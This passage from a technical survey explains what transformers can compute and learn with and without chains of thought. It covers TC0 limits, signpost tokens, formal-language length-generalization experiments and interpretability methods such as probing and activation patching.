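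These results all concern transformers that answer in a single pass. A chain of thought gives the transformer an external memory and more rounds of computation. Researchers have proved that transformers with a chain of thought are Turing complete. With suitable weights and enough steps, they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, but the proofs establish only expressive capacity.

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which of these computations the idealized learner can learn from short examples and extend to longer ones. They proved that with a finite alphabet and standard positional encodings, all such problems lie in TC0, however long the chain of thought is. TC0 also limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass.

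1. A C-RASP program generates the chain of thought one symbol at a time, and the input affects later symbols only through a fixed number of counts.
2. On an input of N symbols, no single count exceeds N, so each takes about log N bits.
3. The counts at the last few input positions therefore determine the entire chain of thought, including the final answer.
4. There are only polynomially many possible combinations of these counts. A threshold circuit can compute the counts and look up the answer in a table.

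With five counts and 1,000 symbols, for example, there are about 10^15 combinations, compared with roughly 10^301 bit strings of that length. For a problem outside TC0, the learner must fail at infinitely many training lengths if the test strings can be long enough. This applies to tracking the five cups if TC0 and NC1 differ. A transformer can represent a chain of thought that tracks the cups for any number of swaps, but the idealized learner cannot reliably generalize one from shorter examples.

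### A trace for 1101

Parity is in TC0, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, and with a chain of thought it has a C-RASP program. Kraus and colleagues' program writes E for "even" and then alternates between O and E until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, which has three 1s, it writes E O E O.

| Letters written so far | How many | Rule that applies | Next symbol |
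|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | Start with E | E |
| E | 1 | Not more than three, so alternate | O |
| E O | 2 | Not more than three, so alternate | E |
| E O E | 3 | Not more than three, so alternate | O |
| E O E O | 4 | One more than three, so stop | separator |

The first E stands for a count of zero, and each later letter stands for one of the 1s. After the separator, the program repeats the last letter, O, as its answer and ends. The program compares two counts and looks at the symbols immediately before the one it is about to write, so it never has to find a particular bit.

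A more obvious chain of thought gives the running parity after every bit, which for 1101 is O, E, E, O. To write the third letter, the network must look up the third bit, and the distance back to that bit depends on the length of the input. C-RASP's positional tests cannot perform this lookup because they are either local or periodic. The flat minima that Hahn and Rofin found with this format help a network learn the task at a given length, but they don't imply that it can generalize to longer inputs.

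### Signposts and value changes

To go beyond TC0, Kraus and colleagues let the alphabet grow with the input. They place a different signpost token after each input symbol so that the chain of thought can refer to a position by name. The network only has to check whether two signposts match or one directly follows the other, and need not memorize each one. With these signposts, a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. It records each step of the machine in four symbols: the machine's state, the signpost of the current tape cell, a separator, and the symbol the machine wrote in that cell.

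The machine may have rewritten a cell many times, and C-RASP cannot find the most recent entry. The trace therefore records changes, such as "from 0 to 1", and the network recovers the current symbol by counting. Each symbol's balance starts at 1 if the cell started with that symbol and at 0 otherwise. The network then adds the number of changes to the symbol and subtracts the number of changes from it. The cell now holds the symbol whose balance is 1. For example, if a cell starts with 0, changes to 1, back to 0, and then to 1 again, the balance is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 for the symbol 1 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the symbol 0, so the cell holds 1.

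Kraus and colleagues tried these formats on transformers with 25 million weights, training them on problems up to size 30 and testing them up to size 60. On Parity, networks that recorded only the changes generalized well to 60 bits, while those that wrote the parity after every bit failed. On the five cups problem, signposts helped networks succeed at up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording value changes as well improved the results further. Signposts also helped networks evaluate nested formulas made of "and", "or" and "not".

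The researchers ran seven random starts with each of three training settings and reported the best three runs, which they chose using a validation set that included longer problems. The results therefore show what gradient training can achieve with these formats more than what it usually achieves. When they trained on up to 50 cup swaps, only one run generalized, even with both aids, and they suspect the networks needed more training.

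The formats also helped three open language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, without further training. Ordinary numbers used as signposts in the prompt generally raised accuracy on the cup and formula tasks, especially on longer problems. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing intermediate steps. They did much better when comments in the program noted each variable's old and new value.

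Zhou and colleagues had combined both ideas for Parity in 2023. They labelled each bit with a letter and had the network write the running parity only at the 1s. Most runs solved strings of 50 bits perfectly once the training strings were longer than 35 bits. But transformers find the most frequent symbol well without help, and on that task a chain of thought with no short RASP-L program made length generalization worse.

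### A relative positional encoding that restores Turing completeness

In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) reached a more positive result with a finite alphabet. They simulated counter machines, which can compute anything a Turing machine can, using a few counters that they raise, lower and compare with zero. The chain of thought lists the machine's moves, and a counter's current value is its starting value plus the changes made by those moves. Their machine for Parity repeatedly subtracts 2 from the number of 1s. It accepts if the count reaches zero and rejects if the count falls below zero, because it then has no further move.

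Without positional encodings, this method can carry out any computation that depends only on how often each symbol occurs. This includes every problem whose input is a row of a's, such as deciding whether the number of a's is prime. This result is consistent with the TC0 theorem of Kraus and colleagues because their proof allows a separate table for each input length. There is only one row of a's of each length, so the table for that length can store the answer. In this setting, even a problem that no algorithm can solve may belong to TC0.

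The method fails when the order of the symbols matters. Jiang and colleagues prove that it cannot recognise palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. To check a palindrome of N bits, a network needs to know the whole first half. That half has 2^(N/2) possibilities, too many for a fixed number of counts to distinguish. TC0 circuits can recognise palindromes easily by comparing each symbol with its mirror image, so TC0 is a loose upper limit on what the idealized learner can learn with a finite alphabet and standard encodings.

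Jiang and colleagues remove this limit with a special relative positional encoding, a signal that depends on a pair of positions. The encoding treats the current length of the text as a code. The length 43 is 101011 in binary, and the digits after the first zero are 1011, so at position 43 the encoding marks positions 1, 3 and 4. For the input 1011, the network writes filler symbols until the marked positions are exactly those that hold a 1. The length is then a number that a counter machine can work with. This makes the construction universal, but an input of 40 bits requires a text of more than two trillion symbols.

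Jiang and colleagues trained networks on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising primes and checking multiplications, using inputs of up to 100 symbols, and tested them on inputs of up to 300. With numbers in binary and the special encoding, the networks were 100 percent accurate at every length. Without the encoding, accuracy was between 64 and 95 percent on the training lengths and below 1 percent on longer inputs.

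| Alphabet | Positional signal | What the idealized learner can learn with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | None or standard | Only problems in TC0, and not palindromes |
| Finite | Special relative encoding | Anything a Turing machine can compute |
| Growing | None or standard, plus signposts | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Both universal constructions let the network identify any position in an input of any length. Kraus and colleagues use the growing alphabet for this, and Jiang and colleagues use the relative encoding. Kraus and colleagues note that nobody has yet trained a language model with that encoding. They also expect their TC0 limit to hold for the rotary encoding, which is common in current models. Real models have a finite alphabet, but their inputs are also limited in length. Kraus and colleagues calculate that half as many signposts as the maximum number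 of symbols in an input would be enough.

### How far the idealized learner resembles gradient training

Unlike any real training run, the idealized learner receives every string up to a given length, fits them all perfectly, and finds a solution of nearly the lowest possible complexity. Kraus and colleagues trained their Parity networks on 2 million samples, while there are about 2 billion strings of up to 30 bits. Gradient training may also never reach the simplest solution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge these gaps but argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep position-based attention to distant symbols small, so ordinary training may at least share the idealized learner's bias against such attention.

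Yang and colleagues argue that if generalization is hard for a learner with these advantages, it must be harder for gradient training on limited data. This is right about guarantees for a whole class of tasks but less certain for a single task, because gradient training favors different solutions and chooses from a different set of candidates. For example, Chiang and Cholak's transformer for Parity uses the fraction i/n as a positional signal. This transformer is not among the idealized learner's candidates, because the effect of i/n changes with where the input starts. The learner's failure on Parity therefore depends partly on which transformers the theory allows.

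The theory has nevertheless predicted experiments well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Generalization succeeded on the 13 languages for which they had found a C-RASP program with positional tests and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists. Membership in TC0 could not have predicted these results because, as *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out, tasks in TC0 can differ greatly in length generalization. But Huang and colleagues had searched for training settings that worked well on strings of up to 100 symbols, so the successes show only that some settings work. Later experiments also found tasks on which C-RASP predicts wrongly.

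*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that a short program makes a task easy to learn. A small transformer might find the solution by chance, but a large one with random weights mixes many computations together, and nothing distinguishes the useful one until it begins to reduce the loss. This objection is about whether training finds the solution at all, so it doesn't apply to the conjecture of Zhou and colleagues, which covers only networks that already do well on their training lengths.

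Henry and colleagues also analyse a more realistic learner, called Guess & Check. It draws random weights until it finds a set that fits all the training examples, so it favours solutions that take up more of the space of possible weights, as gradient training also appears to do. According to their bounds, when a large network learns a task that a small one could do, Guess & Check needs fewer examples than a learner that may pick any network fitting the data. But Guess & Check still doesn't follow a slope, as gradient training does. Kraus and colleagues leave open how gradient training could generalize reliably to longer chains of thought.

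## Training experiments on formal languages

To find out which solutions gradient training reaches, researchers train many networks on formal languages and test them on new strings, usually longer than the ones they were trained on.

Delétang and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments by training 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. They compared the simple recurrent network, the LSTM and the transformer with two recurrent networks that have extra memory, the Stack-RNN and the Tape-RNN. At each step, these two blend the possible operations on their stack or tape, for example 70 percent "push" and 30 percent "pop", so that they can be trained by gradient descent.

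The researchers trained all the networks on sequences of length 1 to 40. They scored each network by the share of output symbols it got right, averaged over lengths from 41 to 500, and counted 90 percent or more as success. For each architecture and task, they reported the best score from ten random starts.

| Task | Simple recurrent | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
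| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Sort symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Guessing scores 20 percent on sorting and 50 percent on the other three tasks. The scores largely match the kind of memory each architecture has. Reversing a string requires a stack, and duplicating one requires a tape. Sorting requires only a count of each symbol, which suits the LSTM and the transformer.

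Delétang and colleagues reported the best run because they wanted to know whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. The transformer's 52 percent on Parity is a stronger negative result for this reason, since it is the best score across runs and five positional encodings. But the table doesn't show how often a recurrent network succeeds. Averaging over lengths can also hide a failure on longer inputs. On a yes-or-no task, a network that was perfect up to 408 symbols and guessed from there on would still score 90 percent, although the researchers' plots of accuracy at each length would show the drop.

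"Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy" limits its conclusions to these tasks and this way of training. An architecture that it places at one level of the hierarchy may fail other tasks at that level, or solve some from a higher one. The Tape-RNN, for instance, failed to multiply binary numbers. Multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, and the network has fewer steps than that, so this failure reflects a limit on expressive capacity. The transformer also failed on Parity, but Chiang and Cholak's construction proves that a transformer can express it, so the scores alone cannot show whether a failure reflects such a limit.

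### Seven theories and 19 tasks

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues checked the seven theories of what transformers can do against small transformers trained on the 19 tasks.

In one experiment, the training and test inputs had the same size n, from 8 to 256. Every run took 2,048 training steps, whether it had 256 training examples or 65,536. The researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 percent and perfect accuracy scored 100 percent. They set the threshold at 90 percent, which means answering a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 95 percent of the time. They graded a task "easy" if at least one network reached this threshold at n = 256, and "hard" otherwise.

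The other experiment tested length generalization. Networks trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and had to pass at every tested size up to 256. For each task, the researchers tried 27 configurations, combining three network sizes with nine positional encodings, and trained each from five random starts. They graded a task easy if any of its 135 networks passed. Three tasks have no grade in this experiment because the researchers had to alter them to make the longer tests meaningful.

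| Theory | Matches, same size | "Hard" predictions that held | "Easy" predictions that held | Matches, longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 | 10 of 16 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 | 8 of 16 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 | 8 of 16 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 | 8 of 16 |
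| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 6 |

The two middle columns refer to the same-size experiment. In that experiment, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions across all seven theories were correct, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. Part of the difference arises because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard. Predicting "hard" for every task would therefore have matched 11 outcomes, more than TC0 or MPC did.

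The rest arises because an "easy" label doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights, whether the label comes from an upper or a lower bound. TC0's low score is therefore not evidence against the theorem behind it.

The two experiments sometimes gave different results for the same task. In the same-size experiment, networks trained on strings of 256 bracket pairs failed to learn Dyck-1 with unlimited nesting. In the other experiment, one network trained on at most 32 pairs handled 256. That network had no positional encoding, whereas every network in the same-size experiment used a rotary one. When the researchers limited the nesting to four levels, the results were reversed. Networks learned the task at every size they were trained on, but none generalized from short strings to 256 pairs.

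### Parity on eight bits

The most surprising failure in the same-size experiment was on Parity with eight-bit strings. There are only 256 such strings, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each one about 256 times, and a lookup table would have been enough to classify them all. But after training, the five networks were right on only 49.7 to 59.1 percent of their own training examples.

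Expressive capacity cannot explain this, because a transformer can average the eight bits with one attention head, and a small network like the 1986 design can compute the parity from that average. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the star-free, AC0 and C-RASP theories, which all classify Parity as hard, predict the right outcome for the wrong reason. They suspect that the sensitivity theory is closest to the right explanation, since it concerns training.

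Even so, the result at eight bits reflects the length of the runs more than the limits of transformers. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 250,000 training steps, compared with 2,048 for Altabaa and colleagues, and tried three learning rates with five random starts each. Their six-layer transformer learned Parity on ten-bit strings from 364 of the 1,024 possible strings and was right on strings it had not seen, but it failed at 20 bits. Hahn and Rofin, who used a different training set-up, had successful runs at 25 bits. Each failure shows only that one procedure didn't find a solution at one length.

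### A lookup that C-RASP cannot do

One of C-RASP's wrong predictions was on one-hop induction, a task in which the network must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and report the symbol that followed it. In acbdabc, the last symbol is c, and the answer is b because b follows the earlier c in second place. Altabaa and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program does this correctly on every string. Small transformers learned it anyway, and in 5 of the 27 configurations at least one network generalized from 32 symbols to 256.

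This is evidence against using C-RASP to predict what transformers will learn, though it does not contradict any theorem, because C-RASP is only a lower bound. The researchers attribute the wrong prediction to C-RASP's inability to look up a symbol by its content.

However, the test rarely required looking far back. The strings used four symbols, and each symbol was chosen at random from the three that differed from the one before it. The chance that the last symbol does not appear among the d symbols before it is therefore (2/3)^(d−1), or about 2.6 percent for d = 10. A network that looked back only ten places would find the earlier occurrence more than 97 percent of the time, however long the string was, and a C-RASP program with local positional tests could do the same. The networks' success at 256 symbols therefore doesn't establish that they could look up a symbol at any distance.

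Transformers did substantially worse on many of the tasks when every attention head had to take an equal average, as in C-RASP, which is better evidence that content matters. Chaining lookups was also much harder than doing one. Every theory that covers the two-hop version, except C-RASP, predicts that it is easy. But in the same-size experiment transformers solved it only at n = 8, and they never solved the three-hop version.

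### Separate solutions for separate lengths

A network that answers correctly on all its training lengths might have learned one rule for all of them or a different method for each. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by measuring how many examples training needs. In more than 200,000 runs, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned to add numbers modulo m (parity is the case m = 2).

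They also varied whether the network had to write only the final answer, all the running totals after the end of the input, or each running total as soon as it read the corresponding number. For Parity on strings of mixed lengths, the smallest sufficient training sets were as follows:

| Network | What it writes | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 bits | Up to 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Final answer only | 37 | 549 | Not learned |
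| Transformer | Totals after the input | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| Transformer | Totals alongside the input | 27 | 313 | About 2,000 |
| LSTM | Final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| LSTM | Totals after the input | 45 | 692 | About 13,400 |
| LSTM | Totals alongside the input | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The LSTM needs almost no data when the labels match its step-by-step updates. It needs far more when it has to produce the totals after the input ends, because by then its hidden state must hold the whole string. The transformer does better than the LSTM with that format because it can look back at the input.

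To measure how much the lengths help one another, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared one network trained on all lengths from 2 to L with a separate network for each length:

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here N₂ is the number of examples needed for length 2 alone, and so on, and N_joint is the number needed for all the lengths together. If a network uses one rule for every length, examples of one length help with the others and κ is well above 1. For addition modulo 5 on up to ten numbers, a transformer that wrote its totals after the input had κ = 0.28, meaning that training one network for all nine lengths took about 3.6 times as many examples as training a separate network for each length. In the other two formats, the transformer's κ was about 1 or lower. Recurrent networks had κ well above 1 except when they had to write the totals after the input.

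Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion. They filled some training sets with the shortest strings first and added longer ones only when those ran out. With these sets, the transformer that output totals after the input needed 824 examples to learn Parity on up to ten bits. They had held out a fifth of the strings for testing, which left only about 816 shorter than ten bits, so the transformer succeeded only once its training set included some ten-bit strings. An LSTM that output its totals alongside the input needed seven very short examples.

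These figures are indirect evidence of what a network has learned, because they come from the amount of data, not the weights. They are consistent with the tests at twice the maximum training length, where the transformers performed at chance in every format and the LSTM that wrote its totals alongside the input was perfect on Parity. But the transformers followed the design of GPT-2, which normally learns a separate positional signal for each place in the text. The signals for places beyond the training lengths would then be untrained, which could explain the failure at double length without any difference in the rule learned. This would not explain the low κ, which concerns only lengths that occurred in training.

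The LSTM was not always reliable either. With only final answers as training targets, it was perfect on 40-bit inputs after training on up to 20 bits, but close to chance on 60-bit inputs after training on up to 30.

### Recurrence and longer sequences of changes

Recurrence can also help a transformer. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary transformers with a recurrent transformer on a version of the five cups problem in which five people swap coloured balls in pairs. The recurrent transformer runs the input through the same layers once for every swap, so the number of sequential steps grows with the problem and the TC0 limit for transformers of fixed depth doesn't apply. The networks were trained on 2 to 10 swaps and learned only from the final arrangement. An answer counted as correct only if all five balls were in the right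 place, and a random arrangement would be correct less than 1 percent of the time.

| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7 layers | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, 12 wider layers | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent, 1 layer | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Recurrent, 4 wider layers | 99.4 | 35.1 |

The one-layer recurrent transformer and the seven-layer ordinary one used about the same amount of computation in training, and both had perfect accuracy on up to ten swaps. At 40 to 80 swaps, every network in the study had close to zero accuracy. If the researchers had stopped testing at 19 swaps, the larger recurrent network would have seemed to have learned the general rule.

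A shortage of steps cannot explain its failure, because it ran one round for every swap at every length. Extra rounds helped only a little. In one recurrent network, 25 percent more rounds raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0 to 29.4 percent, but three times as many rounds gave only 24.4 percent. Extra rounds did not fix its failure at 40 to 80 swaps.

Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, built a network that combines neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one vector is left. All rounds use the same weights, and a string of 500 symbols takes nine rounds. Using the same training and test lengths as Delétang and colleagues, they tested it on 21 regular languages. It was perfect on 18 of them and scored between 96.0 and 98.5 percent on the other three, which were Dyck-1 languages with up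 to 6, 8 or 12 levels of nesting. With longer training strings, those three scores rose to at least 99.9 percent. Pert and colleagues attribute the original errors to short training strings that did not contain enough of the possible combinations, so the errors came from the training data rather than the architecture.

The longest tests appear in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, which describes networks with 275 million weights that trained on lists of 8 to 256 assignments to variables, as in a computer program. The tests went up to 64,000 assignments, and the tasks came in four levels of difficulty:

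- giving a variable a value that never changes,
- overwriting it with a new value,
- adding a number to it,
- swapping it with another variable.

Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture designed for language models, stayed perfect on the three easier levels up to 64,000 assignments. It learned swaps at the training lengths, but one version failed on lists any longer than those, and another at about ten times the training length. Transformers generalized imperfectly even on the easiest level, although theorists have proved that transformers can represent it at every length.

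The version of Gated DeltaNet that failed sooner on swaps had no negative factors in its memory updates, yet it generalized on the addition tasks, which require periodic counting. An earlier proof seemed to rule this out. It showed that networks of this kind cannot do tasks that require periodic counting, such as Parity, if none of the factors by which they update their memory is negative. But the proof assumed exact arithmetic. The same paper proves that with rounded numbers such a network can tell whether a string of a's has an even length. The experiment therefore showed that the earlier upper bound did not apply to networks that run on actual computers.

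### Choices that change the verdict

The same architecture can pass or fail the same task depending on how researchers train it and report the results. Positional encoding is one of the most important choices, and the best encoding depends on the task. In the length generalization tests by Altabaa and colleagues, relative encodings worked for one-hop induction, sinusoidal encodings worked for retrieving an item from one of the first 20 places in a list, and Dyck-1 with unlimited nesting needed no encoding. In tests by Pert and colleagues, a transformer with a randomized rotary encoding scored 98.7 percent on a Dyck-1 language with up to 12 levels of nesting, higher than any other network. On modular arithmetic it scored 31.4 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for a transformer without an encoding.

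Adding a standard sinusoidal encoding to the one-layer recurrent transformer of Jung and colleagues lowered its accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6 to 18.0 percent. Those inputs represented each swap with a single symbol. When the inputs instead spelled out each swap in several words, the network without positional encoding could not learn even the training lengths. With the sinusoidal encoding, it achieved perfect accuracy on the training lengths but only 0.3 percent just beyond them.

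Results also vary with the random start. In a six-layer recurrent transformer without positional encoding, three starts gave 29.4, 17.8 and 10.8 percent on 20 to 40 swaps, so it matters whether researchers report the best run or the average. Delétang and colleagues tested whether networks could tell if the first and last symbols of a string are the same, and Pert and colleagues used the same task. The simple recurrent network scored 100 percent in the earlier study, which reports the best of ten starts, but 77.4 percent in the later one, which reports the mean of three. The studies also differ in other settings, so the reporting method may not explain the whole gap. The choice hardly matters on Parity, where the simple recurrent network and the LSTM scored 100 percent in both studies and the transformers scored close to 50.

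Altabaa and colleagues would have assigned some different grades if they had averaged across runs. They graded one variant of Parity, in which only two or three hidden bits count, as easy at n = 256, but at each input size of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded. Similarly, only one of 135 networks generalized on Dyck-1 with unlimited nesting. A single success proves that training can find a solution, but ranking architectures by their best runs may give a different order from ranking them by what they usually learn.

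More detailed labels can also turn a failure into a success. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers to say whether a particular connection appears in a list of connections between points. The networks failed when the only label was the final answer. In another version, the question came before the list and every connection was labelled as a match or not. Networks then solved the task at every size except 128, where the best one reached 87 percent, and one configuration generalized to lists eight times as long as any in training. Grading the task on this version would have lowered C-RASP's matches from 16 of the 19 outcomes to 15 and raised TC0's from 10 to 11.

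## Inspecting trained networks for the method they use

A network might solve Parity by switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1, or by counting the 1s and looking up the total in a memorized table. Correct answers do not show which method it uses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, treats whether a language model merely looks up answers as a question about its algorithm. He quotes the vision scientist David Marr, who wrote that even with a fixed way of representing a problem "there are often several possible algorithms" for solving it.

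Researchers can look inside a trained network to test which method it uses. For each candidate method, they can predict something about the numbers inside the network, and a failed prediction is evidence against that method.

### Clusters of hidden states

If a recurrent network works like a finite-state automaton, its hidden states should fall into a fixed number of tight clusters, and reading a given symbol should move every state in a cluster to the same next cluster. Hidden states that spread out continuously, or clusters that grow in number as strings get longer, would be evidence that the network doesn't work this way.

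Delétang and colleagues looked for such clusters by plotting the hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most. On Parity they found the four clusters already mentioned, though two would be enough, and labelled them by the running answer and the last symbol. They attributed the extra pair to the network also computing whether the number of 0s is odd or even, but that would be a different four-state machine. After both 10 and 100, the running answer is "odd" and the last symbol is 0, so a machine that tracks the last symbol is in the same state both times, while one that tracks the parity of the 0s is not. Both machines answer Parity correctly at every length, so they can be distinguished only by their hidden states. The plot, which is coloured by the previous state and the current symbol, fits the last-symbol machine better.

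The same researchers checked whether a Stack-RNN uses its stack on Parity. On a 100-bit string, it never pushed a symbol. It only popped the empty stack, which does nothing, or left it alone. Its hidden states formed the same four clusters as those of the simple recurrent network. The architecture could store symbols on a stack, but this network solved the task as a finite-state automaton. The unused ability counts as expressive capacity, since nothing indicates that these weights had ever learned to push.

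A Stack-RNN trained to reverse strings pushed every symbol onto its stack until the input ended and then popped them one by one, as a pushdown automaton would. Its hidden state mostly reflected the last symbol it had read. On arithmetic with brackets, another Stack-RNN pushed its running result at each opening bracket and popped it at the closing one.

Clusters can also help explain a failure. In one task, a walker on a ring of five places steps forward, steps back or stays put, and the network must report where the walker ends up. The best transformer did much better than chance on long inputs but did not solve the task. Its first layer spread attention evenly, so it measured the proportion of each move rather than the count. At 20 moves, its final activations formed five clear clusters, one for each place. The clusters moved closer together as the inputs grew, because one extra move changes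 a proportion by only 1/n, where n is the input length.

### Shortcuts to automata

A transformer could imitate an automaton by using one layer for each input symbol, but it usually has far fewer layers than that. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how transformers can imitate automata with so few layers. They define a shortcut as a series of networks, one for each input length T, that reproduce the automaton's states exactly while their depth grows more slowly than T.

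One shortcut combines the effects of symbols before applying them to any state. In Parity, a 1 means "switch" and a 0 means "keep". For 1011, the network combines three switches and one keep into a single switch, then applies it to the starting state.

1. The four symbols become switch, keep, switch, switch.
2. The first pair combines into "switch", and the second pair, two switches, into "keep".
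3. These two results combine into "switch".
4. Applied to the starting state "even", this gives "odd".

This is the same pairing as in the NC1 circuit for Parity. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can imitate any finite-state automaton this way, with depth proportional to log T. Many automata need only a fixed number of layers, but the one for the five cups needs a number that grows with T, unless TC0 equals NC1.

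Parity has an even shorter shortcut that needs only one layer. Attention adds up the bits, and the small network at each position converts the total into "odd" or "even". For the input 1011, the total is 3, and the stored answer for 3 is "odd". With the usual activation functions, the small network has to learn the answer for each total separately, so this shortcut is in effect a memorized table.

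The shortcut should therefore fail on unfamiliar totals, even in strings of a familiar length. About 99.8 percent of random 100-bit strings have between 35 and 65 1s, so other totals would rarely appear in training. As expected, Liu and colleagues' transformers became less accurate as the share of 1s in the test strings moved away from one half, and they did poorly on totals that had been rare in training. An LSTM remained perfectly accurate, as did a transformer that wrote out each state and attended mainly to recent text. The total would make no difference to a running two-state method, so these results count against the ordinary transformers having used one.

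This evidence still comes from the networks' answers. The researchers offer counting as a possible explanation and do not claim that trained networks match their constructions. They did find a partial match inside one network, which had to track a walker on a line with a wall at each end. Some of its attention heads picked out the most recent time the walker reached a wall, as the researchers' construction requires.

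Gradient training found accurate shallow networks for all 19 automata in the study, although the scores come from the best of 20 runs. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) extends the shortcuts to automata that compute a number for each string. It does not establish whether transformers trained for practical tasks use these shortcuts.

### Reading and editing activations

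Researchers often look for a method's intermediate results with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Yetman compares this with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and about the ink at the factory where it was printed. People who navigate by the map use only the information about the streets. An internal state is part of the network's method only if it helps cause the behaviour, which researchers can test by changing the state and checking whether the behaviour changes.

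Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an example of both steps. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read the state of all 64 squares from its activations almost perfectly. When they edited the activations to change a square, the network's moves suited the altered board. Earlier attempts with the same kind of probe had failed because researchers looked for "black" and "white", whereas the network encoded "mine" and "yours". A failed probe can therefore mean that the researchers looked for the wrong quantity.

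In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used probes and edits to identify which of four methods language models used for a version of the cups problem. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement.

Every rearrangement is either odd or even, depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. The final order is odd when the number of odd rearrangements is odd, so finding its parity is the Parity task. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders. The four methods imply different predictions about what a probe can read at layer l of a network working on T steps.

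| Method | How it works | Share of orders readable at layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one rearrangement per layer | l/T |
| Parallel | Finds every order in a fixed number of layers | All, after those layers |
| Associative | Combines neighbouring blocks, which double in length at each layer | 2^l/T |
| Parity-associative | Finds the parity early, then the rest by doubling | Doubles, but all parities are readable early |

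The edits used a technique called activation patching. The researchers ran the model on a "clean" sequence and on a "corrupted" one with a different first rearrangement. They then repeated the corrupted run, but at one layer they copied in the clean activations for the first t positions. Let D be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The effect of the edit is

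(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

which is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer. At the start, restoring the first position is enough. In deeper layers, information about the first rearrangement has moved to later positions, so the edit has to cover more of them. That stretch should lengthen by one position per layer under the sequential method and double under the associative one.

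Li and colleagues found the associative pattern in some models and the parity-associative pattern in others, but no evidence of the sequential or parallel methods. Probing and patching always identified the same pattern in a given model. In the parity-associative models, patching at intermediate layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as expected if the model had already computed the parity but not yet the rest of the answer. Some early attention heads in these models also concentrated on odd rearrangements, while no head in the associative models did.

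In some associative models, a linear probe could not recover the parity at any layer, although the models output the correct order, which determines the parity. A failed probe therefore does not show that a network lacks the information.

Models with the same architecture could learn different methods. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative methods, and sometimes the order of the training examples determined which one a model learned. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had first been trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative method if they had not. Training on parity alone beforehand made models more likely to learn the parity-associative method.

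Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length, so the difference between them showed only in their errors on longer sequences. The parity-associative models began to get the order wrong while still getting its parity right. The associative models began to get the order and its parity wrong at the same length, and they generally did better on longer sequences.

### Translating weights into a program

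Probes and patching test methods that researchers have already thought of. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead start from the weights and work towards a program. They trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols, then translated the trained models into D-RASP, a relative of C-RASP that keeps the weighted averages of real attention.

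1. The translation gives each path through the network its own variable. The resulting program computes exactly what the network does, provided that layer normalization can be replaced by rescaling with a fixed factor.
2. A pruning step removes lines that have little effect on the output.
3. Where possible, a named operation such as "find the matching symbol" replaces a table of learned numbers.
4. The program counts as a success if it gives the same output as the network on at least 90 percent of inputs of up to 150 symbols.

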